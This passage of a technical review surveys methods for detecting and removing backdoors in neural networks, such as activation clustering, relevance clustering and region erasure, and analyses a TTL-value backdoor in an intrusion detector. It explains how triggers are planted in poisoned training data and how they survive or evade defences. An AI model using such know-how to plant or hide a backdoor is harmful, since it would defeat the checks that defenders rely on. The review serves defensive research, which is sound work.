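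The ranking in step 5 uses only averages, so it doesn't measure uniformity. Uniformity matters in step 4, because rows with the same dominant contribution lie close together and form a dense cluster, and in step 6, when the analyst looks for repeated values. The analyst could also calculate how much each contribution varies within a cluster.

Using the median instead of the average would guard against single extreme flows. In a cluster of 20 flows, one flow with a byte-count contribution of 120 can raise the average by 6 while hardly affecting the median. The algorithm of Høyheim and colleagues allows this because it leaves open the choice of "centre function", which summarises a cluster, and "difference function", which compares the summaries. They write that they used squaring as the centre function and averaging as the difference function, but the algorithm only works the other way round.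 Squaring alone would leave two tables of different lengths, so one could not be subtracted from the other.

### Activation clustering

The procedure draws on activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). A poisoned classifier might label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the outputs of the last hidden layer.

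They trained a network on untrusted data and recorded these outputs for every training example. For each class, they reduced the outputs to ten dimensions and split the examples into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres, until the groups stop changing.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a few inverted pixels in one corner, traffic signs with a sticky note, and film reviews signed "travelerthehorse". With 10% of the digits poisoned, it separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. On the signs and reviews, its accuracy was 100%.

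The method also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, although k-means could have split that class by digit. They suggest that the network never had to learn to tell these three digits apart, but still had to distinguish them from the digits the attacker had mislabelled.

Because k-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, the analyst has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining the network without one group and then using it to classify that group. The retrained network mostly gave clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples their true class. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, takes less computation. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but a poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as its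 clean version.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images do not separate well in the hidden layer when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of image sets with and without backdoor examples overlapped too much to tell the sets apart. Those backdoors were weaknesses in models that nobody had poisoned, so the result is weaker evidence about planted triggers.

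Activation clustering does not show which feature is the trigger, because each output of the last hidden layer mixes many features. To identify the trigger, Chen and colleagues examined the inputs in each cluster, averaging the images and listing the main topic words of the reviews. The words for one cluster of 479 reviews included the signature. With flow records, an analyst could similarly compare the original values of every feature between clusters. Clustering the contributions instead shortens that search because it also shows which features changed the score.

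### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the contributions themselves. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, calculates an LRP map for each image of a class and shrinks the maps to the same size. It then applies spectral clustering, which links similar maps into a network and uses the network's eigenvalues to find groups with few links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, which a person then examines.

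The method was applied to classifiers for a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One classifier, an older type without a deep network, recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. The explanations of its horse classifications fell into four groups. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classification as a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from car to horse.

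The method also showed that the neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues had added the padding because the network accepts only square images. They had missed this flaw when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand.

The source tag worked much like a trigger, although neither flaw was a planted backdoor. The researchers found both flaws without knowing what to look for, as someone searching for an unknown trigger would have to. But the tag was far more common than most triggers would be. A defect in a fifth of a class forms a large cluster, while a poisoning rate of 1% may leave only a few cases.

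The tag also split into two groups because its position in the map differed between portrait and landscape pictures. Pahde and colleagues note that clustering input maps works only for defects that appear in similar places. In their skin-cancer classifier, this clustering found the black circle left by a microscope, but images with a ruler stayed scattered until the researchers used the relevance of hidden units instead of pixels. Flow records don't have this problem because each feature is always in the same column.

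### When clustering fails

Clustering cannot reveal a trigger that contributes 0 to every flow in the data, as the trigger in the worked ReLU network did in untriggered records. Høyheim and colleagues mention that a defender may lack triggered data when using a public model that someone else trained, or in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. A defender could analyse live traffic instead, but would then find the trigger only after the attacker had used it.

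A handful of triggered flows may also be too few to form a cluster. If 1,000 benign predictions include 10 triggered ones and the minimum cluster size is 15, HDBSCAN can label all 10 as noise, which step 5 skips. Høyheim and colleagues succeeded with a poisoning rate of 1%, but they caution that the required share depends on the data and the model. Lowering the minimum size allows smaller clusters, but the analyst may then have to inspect many accidental ones. Reducing the dimensions can hide a small group before clustering begins. If 1% of the rows are at right angles to all the others, the direction that separates them has a variance of only about 0.02, while the total variance can be as high as 1. An analyst who keeps just two directions may discard the one that separates the triggered flows.

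At the other extreme, the triggered flows may form the largest cluster. This could happen in traffic recorded during an attack, or when ordinary traffic splits into many small clusters. Step 5 would then treat the trigger as normal. With only two clusters, the ranking stays the same, because squaring a difference removes its sign. But the analyst should check both clusters for repeated values, since the smaller one would contain ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the attacker cannot poison more than half of a class. Pahde and colleagues found that a dominant artefact, such as a timestamp they had inserted into medical images, may not show up clearly as an outlier.

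Results can also change with the settings. The manual for hdbscan, another Python implementation, shows this with images of handwritten digits. Raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 30 merged some clusters, and raising it to 60 left two clusters and turned most points into noise. The main reason was a second setting, which controls how dense a region must be and by default equals the minimum cluster size. With this second setting kept at 15, most of the original clusters returned, but some of the smaller ones did not, and a trigger could easily be in one of those. Høyheim and colleagues published their code, but their paper gives no settings for HDBSCAN or kernel PCA and does not test whether the result holds when those settings change.

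A second cluster can appear even when the classifier has no backdoor. By default, scikit-learn's version of HDBSCAN never returns just one cluster, so it may split a clean classifier's benign predictions. Benign traffic also includes different activities, such as web browsing, email, backups and domain-name lookups, and a classifier may rely on different features to label each as benign. Lookups, for example, normally go to port 53. If the classifier has learned that such flows are harmless, they could form a small cluster in which the port has the same original value every time and makes a large, nearly constant contribution. The procedure would rank the port first, as it would a planted trigger, and an analyst would need to know what port 53 is for to explain why.

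## A test on network intrusion detection

Høyheim and colleagues tested the procedure on an intrusion detector that they had backdoored themselves, so they knew which feature the procedure should rank first. The trigger was a single TTL value in one experiment and a pair of TTL values in the other, and the procedure ranked the trigger features first both times. They then edited the detector's weights, after which the triggers hardly affected the detection of malicious traffic.

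### The detector and its training data

The flows came from the AIT Netflow Data Set, which the Austrian Institute of Technology describes as synthetic. The simulated attacks also included uploading a web shell, a script that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. Høyheim and colleagues pooled the recordings from all eight test networks, kept 20% of the flows for testing and used 20% of the rest for validation. The detector was a small fully connected network with 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. They trained it for at most 20 passes through the data.

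An attacker on a real network controls packets rather than flow records, so the trigger had to be something packets can produce. Høyheim and colleagues chose the TTL, as Bachl and colleagues had done in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*. They put the trigger into 1% of the data, "equally distributed among malicious and benign traffic", and relabelled the triggered malicious flows as benign. About 9,600 malicious flows (16% of the total) changed label if this means half and half, but only about 600 if it means 1% of each class. Either way, some triggered flows were harmless, so a cluster of triggered flows will not consist entirely of disguised attacks.

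### One TTL value

TTL_max lies between 62 and 64 in the original data, and the first trigger set it to 66. Clustering the benign predictions produced two main groups.

| TTL_max | Large cluster | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2,363 | 0 |
| 63 | 19,710 | 0 |
| 64 | 16,566 | 0 |
| 66 | 3 | 3,233 |

The small cluster contains 3,233 of the 3,236 triggered flows, or 99.9%, and no other flows. The average contribution of TTL_max differed more between the clusters than that of any other feature. An analyst who followed the ranking would look at TTL_max first and find the same value, 66, in every flow of the small cluster.

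The two clusters contain 41,875 flows, of which 3,236 (7.7%) carry the trigger, although Høyheim and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data. The experiment therefore shows that the clustering works when about one in thirteen flows predicted benign carries the trigger, but not how well it would find a rarer trigger.

### Two TTL values

The second trigger set TTL_max to 66 and TTL_min to 61. The clusters were less distinct this time.

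| TTL_min, TTL_max | Large cluster | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 62, 62 | 2,089 | 0 |
| 63, 63 | 19,314 | 0 |
| 64, 64 | 16,424 | 0 |
| 61, 66 | 430 | 3,143 |

Triggered flows made up 8.6% of the total. The small cluster again consisted entirely of triggered flows, but it contained only 88% of them (3,143). The other 430 ended up among the ordinary flows. TTL_max and TTL_min differed most between the clusters, and they contributed most towards the benign label in the small one. An analyst could identify the trigger from the small cluster alone, because its flows all have the same values for these two features, and a search for those values would find the other 430.

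Høyheim and colleagues note that the differences in contribution were smaller than with one trigger feature. They suggest that the method may be less robust against triggers spread over several features, but add that the data or these particular backdoors could also explain the result. One would expect some weakening, since with two trigger features each can contribute less and together they can still outweigh the evidence of an attack. The two experiments also used separately trained networks, so part of the difference may come from training.

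In every ordinary flow in the table, TTL_min equals TTL_max. The trigger is unusual in three ways: 61 is a new minimum, 66 is a new maximum, and the two differ. The classifier could have learned to respond to any of these. The contributions show that it used both features, but not whether 66 alone would have been enough.

### Inserting the suspect value

A cluster with one repeated value may indicate a backdoor trigger but doesn't prove there is one. To test this, Høyheim and colleagues overwrote the TTL fields of clean flows with the suspect values and ran the detector again. The table shows the share of flows that the detector classified correctly.

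| Trigger | Flows | Unaltered | Suspect value inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTL_max | All | 99.29% | 97.79% |
| | Benign | 99.48% | 99.98% |
| | Malicious | 91.34% | 5.19% |
| TTL_max and TTL_min | All | 99.37% | 97.68% |
| | Benign | 99.57% | 99.99% |
| | Malicious | 90.91% | 0.00% |

The detector recognised only about one attack in twenty when TTL_max was set to 66, and none when both values were inserted. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because few flows are malicious, so an analyst has to check the malicious flows separately.

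These figures seem to come from a fairly small sample. A fifth of the full data would be about 384,000 flows, but all the accuracies match a sample of 10,000 flows, of which 231 are malicious. If so, the first trigger reduced detected attacks from 211 to 12, and the second from 210 to 0. Drops this large could not be due to chance, but a difference of half a percentage point would be a single attack.

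Insertion is more direct than any contribution because it measures the suspect value's effect on the classification. It also works well for TTL, since a flow whose highest TTL is 66 and whose lowest is 63 can exist. However, it requires known attacks, which an operator without labelled malicious traffic could stage on a test network.

The same test could show whether an attacker can use a range of values or only the exact trigger. An analyst should insert neighbouring values too, because the training data contained no TTL_max of 65 or 67 and a ReLU network's score can keep rising beyond the highest value it was trained on. For the second trigger, inserting 61 and 66 separately would show whether both are needed. A drop in detection would show that the classifier depends on the inserted value, but not that someone planted the dependence.

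### Removing the trigger's paths

To remove the backdoor, Høyheim and colleagues set some of the weights between the trigger feature and the first hidden layer to zero. In the worked ReLU network, the trigger t enters h₁ with a weight of 3. If that weight is set to 0, the sum inside h₁ for the triggered attack is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, so h₁ stays off and the score returns to −2. The duration d still enters h₁ with its original weight.

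Choosing which weights to remove is difficult in a larger network because triggered and clean flows may together use every path. The algorithm therefore looks for typical paths. It defines a flow's path as all the weights connected to units that the flow switches on, so two flows share a path only if they switch on the same units. It keeps only the paths that more than 50 flows in a cluster share. Høyheim and colleagues then zeroed the first-layer weights on the small cluster's remaining paths that started at TTL_max, or at both TTL features in the second experiment. Their method also removes weights that neither triggered nor clean flows use.

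| Trigger | Flows | Unaltered | Suspect value inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTL_max | All | 99.30% | 98.72% |
| | Benign | 99.50% | 98.90% |
| | Malicious | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| TTL_max and TTL_min | All | 99.51% | 99.74% |
| | Benign | 99.71% | 99.96% |
| | Malicious | 90.91% | 90.48% |

The edited detector recognised 90.91% of malicious flows carrying the first trigger, up from 5.19%, and 90.48% of those carrying the second, up from 0.00%. Accuracy on clean data barely changed. For malicious flows, it fell from 91.34% to 90.91% in the first experiment, which would be one attack out of 231, and stayed the same in the second. For benign flows, it rose slightly in both.

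In the first experiment, the edit had the side effect of raising the false alarm rate on harmless flows with a TTL_max of 66 from 0.02% to 1.10%. The edited detector's false alarm rate was 0.50% when harmless flows had a normal TTL.

A simpler edit would be to delete TTL_max from the network by zeroing every weight that starts at it. Another option is to cap TTL_max at 64 in the input. If either worked as well as removing selected paths, the path analysis would be unnecessary for this backdoor. Path analysis would be more useful for a feature the detector needs, such as the packet count, because the analyst could keep some of that feature's paths.

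Høyheim and colleagues also mention that an operator may prefer to keep the backdoor and raise an alert whenever a flow's contributions resemble those of the suspect cluster, which would expose an attacker who used the trigger.

### Pruning and retraining

Bachl and colleagues had much more trouble removing a TTL backdoor. Their trigger changed the TTL of a flow's first packet by one, which made the TTL vary within the flow. This rarely happens in ordinary traffic. The TTL varied in only 965 of more than 2.3 million flows in the CIC-IDS-2017 data, and in 7 of more than 2 million in the UNSW-NB15 data. They planted the backdoor in a neural network with five layers of 512 units and in a random forest of 100 trees. In every case the trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time.

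They first tried pruning, which switches off the units that respond least to clean data, in the hope that these units serve only the backdoor. Pruning did not remove the backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary traffic fell when they pruned too many units. To find out why, they measured how strongly each unit's output correlated with the trigger. Most correlations were between 0 and 1, which suggested that the same units handled both the trigger and normal traffic.

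Fine-tuning, or continuing to train the network on clean data, weakened the backdoor only slightly and took longer than training a new model. Combining it with pruning had a noticeable effect only when the researchers pruned the first layer, and then mainly on the CIC-IDS-2017 data. They think that layer mattered because the trigger was simple.

This agrees with Høyheim and colleagues' success in editing first-layer weights, since a feature can only affect the network through those weights. It doesn't prove that path removal is better than pruning, because the networks, data and triggers were different. Pruning also needs only clean data, while path removal begins after someone has found the trigger feature and collected flows that contain it, which is most of the work.

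Pruning worked better in the random forest. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean records used least, preferring leaves that gave a benign label and lay close to the root. On UNSW-NB15, the backdoor's success rate approached zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% even after they removed 90% of the leaves. On CIC-IDS-2017, the trigger still worked about 30% of the time. They attribute this to ordinary flows in that data set whose TTL also varied, which the forest could not always distinguish from triggered flows.

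Pruning can also work in neural networks for tabular data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted a one-feature trigger in a transformer that predicts forest type from terrain data. They switched off half the output units in its feed-forward layers and fine-tuned it on clean examples. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.2%. Accuracy on clean data fell from 95.4% to 92.1%, a larger drop than Høyheim and colleagues saw. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure its success rate, so they don't know when to stop pruning.

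Once the trigger is known, the most obvious remedy is to delete all training flows with a TTL_max of 66 and train a new detector. Høyheim and colleagues present avoiding retraining as an advantage over activation clustering, but retraining a network of 10,500 weights should take little compute, and it would remove the influence of the false labels from every layer. Path removal makes more sense for an operator who has only the finished model and some traffic that contains the trigger.

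### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Zeroing a feature's first-layer weights stops that feature from activating the backdoor, but the later weights that turned its signal into a benign label remain. Another feature may still be able to send a signal through them. In the worked network, an attack flow with d = 1 and b = 1 scores −2 once t's weight is set to zero. If the attacker keeps the connection open until d = 6, h₁ outputs 4 and h₂ outputs 8. The score is then 8 − 8 + 1 = +1, so the flow passes as benign without the original trigger.

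Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for such alternative triggers in image classifiers. They subtracted a hidden layer's average output for clean images from its average output for the same images with the trigger, which gave a direction in which the trigger moves the layer's output. They then adjusted the pixels of each clean image in small steps to move the layer's output in this direction and make the attacker's class more likely. No pixel could change by more than about an eighth of its range. This worked on more than 90% of the images in 18 of 24 combinations of data set, network and backdoor.

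They repeated the search after applying published defences, including BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its units, and NAD, which fine-tunes it to imitate a clean network. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where chance is about 10%.

| Defence | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |

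A third defence assumed that the defender had recovered the trigger, as the analyst did in the TTL experiments. The defender then fine-tuned the network on triggered images with their correct labels. This reduced the success rate of most of the original triggers to near chance, but the alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

It is less certain that all these successes used the backdoor, because small changes tailored to an image can also mislead a network that nobody has tampered with. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the attacker's class does not show that an image used the backdoor, which is why their search follows the trigger's direction. But since the search rewards movement in that direction, finding such movement afterwards is weak evidence that the backdoor was used. Running the same search on clean and backdoored networks and comparing the results would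 be a stronger test.

The attack may also be harder to carry out on network traffic. An attacker can adjust each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph independently, while the features of a flow depend on one another and on what the attack needs to do. Abad and colleagues also fitted each alternative trigger to a single image and have not yet built one that works on many. Still, Høyheim and colleagues tested the edited detector only with the original TTL values, which does not rule out other triggers. An operator could vary features that an attacker controls, such as duration, packet sizes and timing, and check whether known attacks start to get past the detector.

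### Inconsistent figures and missing comparisons

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Høyheim and colleagues give a total of 1,919,881 flows, but their counts of 60,360 malicious and 1,874,880 benign flows add up to 1,935,240, which is 15,359 more. The accuracies in the text also differ from those in the table.

| Measure | Trigger | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean data | TTL_max | 99.38% | 99.29% |
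| | TTL_max and TTL_min | 99.23% | 99.37% |
| Malicious flows that pass with the trigger | TTL_max | 99.86% | 94.81% |
| | TTL_max and TTL_min | 99.98% | 100.00% |

The backdoors clearly worked by either set of figures. The two sets differ by up to about five points, with the largest gap for the first trigger, so differences of a few tenths of a point between the original and edited detectors should carry little weight.

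A bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from one synthetic data set. Høyheim and colleagues also planted both triggers and trained both detectors themselves, so they knew what they were looking for. They suggest that an outside party should plant the backdoor in future tests. They ran no other detection or removal method on the same data, so the experiments don't show whether activation clustering, for example, would have found the triggers as easily. Running the procedure on a detector without a backdoor would also be useful, because it would show what the top-ranked feature looks like when there is no trigger to find.

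Such gaps are common in this field. Abad and colleagues reviewed published defences and found that more than 73% had been evaluated on one of two easy image collections, and that researchers almost never tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence. When they reran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the results were substantially worse than the published ones.

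### Would counting values have been enough?

Both experiments used trigger values that did not occur in ordinary traffic. Among the ordinary flows in the first experiment's large cluster, TTL_max averages about 63.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the trigger value of 66 is more than four standard deviations above the average. By counting the values of TTL_max, the analyst could have found that there are only four and that 66, the only one outside the range from 62 to 64, appears in thousands of flows. The analyst could then have inserted 66 into known attacks and confirmed the backdoor without computing any contributions.

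Counting has disadvantages. With 121 features, an analyst may find many odd values, especially in features such as byte counts, where a few flows are often far larger than the rest. The labels would not help much to narrow these down, because about 97% of all flows are benign, so a value that occurs only in benign flows is not unusual. Contributions would rule out the odd values that don't affect the classifier's output. On a network that also includes Windows machines, whose packets start with a TTL of 128, 66 would no longer be the highest value, though it might still stand out as an uncommon value between two groups. The experiments don't show how many false leads a count would have produced, so they can't show how much work the contributions saved.

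A harder test would use a trigger made of ordinary values. Pleiter and colleagues built such triggers by setting three features to their most common values, after checking that no clean record had all three at once. They tested these triggers on three transformers and four data sets. The triggers usually succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but they required poisoning up to 3% of the training data, more than triggers with a value outside the normal range did. In the worst case, the average success rate was about 90%.

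Counting the values of each feature separately would not reveal this trigger. The analyst would have to count combinations, and 121 features form 287,980 groups of three. Contributions could narrow the search if the three features stood out together in one cluster. But they could also miss the trigger. Common values are often close to the average, and if the data preparation shifts the average to zero, a feature with such a value contributes almost nothing.

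Clustering the hidden layer might not solve the problem either. Pleiter and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, a defence that finds the direction in which a hidden layer's outputs vary most and looks for records that lie far along it. It separated most of their poisoned records from clean ones, but worked less well on some triggers made of common values. When they chose the values most common in the attacker's target class, the defence mostly failed. In intrusion detection, the equivalent trigger would combine values typical of harmless traffic, such as a TTL_max of 64, a common port and a common packet size.

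## Finding trigger regions in images and trigger words in text

In flow records, each feature has its own column, so an analyst can compare the contribution of TTL_max across thousands of flows. Images and texts have no such columns. The pixel in row 10, column 12 may show sky in one photograph and a wheel in the next, and a trigger sticker may cover that pixel in one image but not in another. In a text, adding one word at the start shifts all the others by one position.

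In an image, a trigger of 8 × 8 pixels divides its effect among 64 features, so each pixel's contribution is small and the analyst has to group neighbouring pixels into regions before the trigger stands out. Triggers are easier to find in text because the analyst can look up the same word in every text, whatever its position. But a trigger phrase divides its contribution among several words, and many models split a rare word into several tokens, whose contributions the analyst has to add up.

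Most triggers work on many inputs, so an analyst can also test a suspicious region by copying it onto other images or by erasing it, then running the model again. Several methods use contributions only to choose the region and then rely on such a test.

### Pasting the region onto other images

*SentiNet* (2018) presents an early detector of this kind, which checks incoming images one at a time. It finds the suspicious region with Grad-CAM, an attribution method for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs several grids of numbers, called feature maps, each of which shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the predicted class's score over each map i, which gives the map a weight αᵢ. The heatmap value at a position is then

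H = max(0, Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ)

where aᵢ is the value of map i at that position. For example, if two maps have weights of 2 and −1, a position with map values of 3 and 1 gets 6 − 1 = 5. A position with values of 0 and 4 gets 0, because the sum is −4. This resembles gradient × input, but for hidden units and with an averaged gradient. The heatmap values don't add up to the score, but each one covers a patch of the image instead of a single pixel.

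The detector then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the part of the image where the heatmap for the predicted class is highest.
2. Classify separate segments of the image to find other classes it might belong to, and remove the areas that matter for those classes. This separates the suspected trigger from the real object.
3. Paste the remaining region onto clean images, in the same position, and count how many change to the suspicious label.
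4. Fill the region with an inert pattern, such as random noise, paste that onto the same images, and record the network's average confidence.
5. Compare both results with those for clean images, and flag the incoming image if they are unusual.

Step 4 is a control. A large region covers much of the image, so the label may change only because the original object is hidden. The inert noise pattern hides just as much but contains no trigger. If the network stays confident with the noise pattern but changes its label with the real region, the region's content must be responsible.

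The detector needs the network's gradients and some clean images, but no examples of the attack. *SentiNet* reports good results against backdoors from poisoned data, backdoors added to already trained networks, and adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. A region can therefore pass the pasting test without a planted backdoor. The method covers only triggers that occupy one connected part of the image and work on many images.

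Pasting can work without contributions. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, assume that the defender sees only the network's labels and has at most about 30 clean images. They copy 16 centred regions of different sizes from the incoming image onto each clean image. For each size, they calculate two shares:

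r = share of pasted images that get the incoming image's label

w = share of pasted images that keep their own label

If a region contains a trigger but little else, r should be close to 1 and w close to 0. For an ordinary region of the same size, r should be low and w high.

A trigger in a corner may lie outside all of the centred regions, so Fu and colleagues also paste in the opposite direction, from the clean images onto the incoming one. If the incoming image keeps its label even though a clean image now covers most of it, a trigger may remain near the edge. With 30 clean images, the two directions require 2 × 16 × 30 = 960 runs of the network for each incoming image. SentiNet uses the heatmap to try fewer regions.

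### Erasing and repainting the region

A self-driving car can't discard a suspicious picture of a stop sign, because it has to react to the sign. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore removes the suspected trigger and classifies what is left. It does this to every incoming image, without first deciding whether the image contains a trigger.

The method computes a Grad-CAM heatmap, scales it to the range from 0 to 1, and covers the area above a threshold with a grey box. Classifying the covered image directly can lower accuracy by as much as 10%. This is again the problem of choosing a reference input, since a grey box is not a realistic substitute for the missing part of a face. A second network therefore repaints the area based on its surroundings. During training, two further networks evaluate the result, one using the whole image and the other only the repainted patch.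 The training images need no labels.

The threshold determines how much of the image the system removes. Doan and colleagues set it to remove as much as possible while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy on held-out images. A defender can measure this loss without knowing the trigger. Doan and colleagues tested the system on networks they had backdoored with a flower, a yellow note, flags on clothing and a facial tattoo.

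| Images | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on clean images, before → after | Accuracy on triggered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.25% | 90.79% → 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German traffic signs | 100% → 0.00% | 96.78% → 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% → 0.12% | 97.04% → 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces | 100% → 0.00% | 91.86% → 91.79% | 91.78% |

On both sets of traffic signs, the network classified repainted images more accurately if they had originally contained a trigger. A likely reason is that the highest heatmap values are on the sticker if there is one, and otherwise on the sign itself. Without a sticker, the system therefore erases part of the sign, and the repainting does not always restore it.

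Februus was less successful when the backdoor worked only on certain people. It reduced the attack's success rate on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues could have reduced it further by removing larger areas, but this would have lowered accuracy. Here the label depends on both the face and the trigger, so the heatmap may attribute the decision partly to each.

### Comparing contributions across many models

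SentiNet and Februus can find a trigger only in an image that contains one. A buyer who wants to check a model before using it usually has only clean images. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for this situation that requires the model's weights and a few clean, labelled images.

For each class, the test takes clean images that the model assigns to other classes and calculates how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributes to the score of the class being tested. Sikka and colleagues call these contributions counterfactual attributions, since they help explain why the model might have predicted a different class. They found that the units that respond to a trigger also respond to ordinary patterns, so a unit can contribute heavily to the attacker's class even when the image has no trigger.

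Next, the test switches on the highest-ranked units, a few at a time, by setting them to twice the largest output in the layer. It records the model's accuracy on the clean images after each step. In a backdoored model, accuracy should collapse after only a few units are switched on, because these are enough to imitate the trigger, whereas in a clean model it should fall more gradually. A separate classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then uses the accuracy curves for all classes to predict whether the model has a backdoor.

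Sikka and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a few units should be enough. An attacker wants the trigger to work even if the camera angle or lighting changes slightly. Training for this penalises weights in the last layer, so units that respond only weakly to the trigger lose their influence and the contributions concentrate on the strongest units. The proof covers only the weights of the last layer and assumes this kind of robust training. The claim that the same units stand out on clean images comes from experiments.

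The researchers tested the method on four collections of image classifiers, half of them backdoored. Three came from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Cassandra looks for small image changes that make the model misclassify many inputs, and Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class.

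| Collection | Models | Counterfactual attributions | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI, round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI, round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI, round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The later rounds contained more kinds of models and triggers. In round 2, a variant of the method had an AUC of 0.95 for backdoors that worked on images of every class, but only 0.55 for those that worked on a single class. The AUC was 0.78 when the attacker had poisoned at least 29% of the training data, and 0.62 when the attacker had poisoned less. The group below 29% could still include poisoning rates far above the 1% used in the experiments on network traffic.

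The method also needs hundreds of labelled models for training. Training that many large image networks takes a lot of computation, but a defender could feasibly train many small intrusion detectors and plant different triggers in them. The final classifier would then have been trained only on the kinds of triggers the defender had thought of.

### A test of region removal in 2026

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) returned to erasing regions, but without gradients or clean images. Its system, TRIM, divides an incoming image into segments with a general-purpose segmentation model, then repaints one segment at a time and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM marks the segment as suspicious. At the end, it repaints all the marked segments in the original image. This is leave-one-out applied to regions, except that TRIM records only whether the label changes,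 not how much the classifier's score changes.

Repainting the main object would also change the label, so TRIM skips segments that cover more than a quarter of the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose this limit after measuring how often known triggers still worked under different limits. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time with a 30% limit, compared with 7.5% with a 10% limit and 8.5% with no limit. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tune the limit this way, although the same limit worked for all the attacks the two researchers tested.

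Over five types of attack on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.94% to 3.77%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.83%, a larger drop than with Februus. On ImageNet-10, which has larger photographs, the average success rate fell from 78.45% to 5.06%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 81.58% to 76.81%. The ImageNet-10 success averages include an attack that worked only 10.46% of the time without any defence, which is about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Without that attack, the average fell from 95.45% to 4.85%.

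The results for less conventional triggers varied more.

| Data set | Trigger | Attack success without defence | With TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two separate triggers | 91.56% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trigger in several scattered parts | 88.21% | 2.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pattern that differs from image to image | 98.12% | 16.34% |
| ImageNet-10 | Meaningful object added to the scene | 91.61% | 5.13% |

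Patterns that differed between images were hardest to remove. TRIM stores descriptions of segments it has checked, but these patterns rarely match a stored description. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also found them harder to isolate as regions. They acknowledge that erasing only one of two triggers may not change the label if each is strong enough by itself.

### Triggers spread over the whole image

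An attacker can also use a colour filter or a faint pattern that covers the whole image. If such a trigger adds 7 points to the score of a 32 × 32 image, each of the 1,024 pixels contributes only about 0.007, and no region stands out. A heatmap may still have a maximum, but erasing the area around it leaves most of the trigger in place.

Looking at hidden units instead of pixels helps only partly with photo filters, which change every pixel slightly but might activate a few units strongly. In TrojAI's round 2, Sikka and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.65 for photo filters and 0.83 for coloured polygons. They attribute the difference to filters being harder to localise.

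The 2026 test of TRIM leaves open whether removing regions works against triggers that cover the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that TRIM cut the success rate of Blended, an attack that usually mixes a faint picture into the entire image, from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10. However, they also state that the triggers in this comparison measured 3 × 3 pixels. TRIM's size limit would also prevent it from repainting a large pattern unless the segmentation happened to split the pattern into smaller pieces.

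Fu and colleagues expect pasting to fail for some of these triggers, because those triggers don't occupy a region separate from the image's legitimate content. So they add random noise to every pixel, at 16 strengths, and measure how often the label stays the same. The noise may destroy a delicate pattern before it hides the actual object. In a test on German traffic signs with a trigger that warps the image slightly, clean images kept their label less often as the noise increased. Triggered images kept theirs less often at first, but then more often again. A detector could therefore tell the two apart, although the noise test doesn't locate the trigger.

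### Scoring words by a vote

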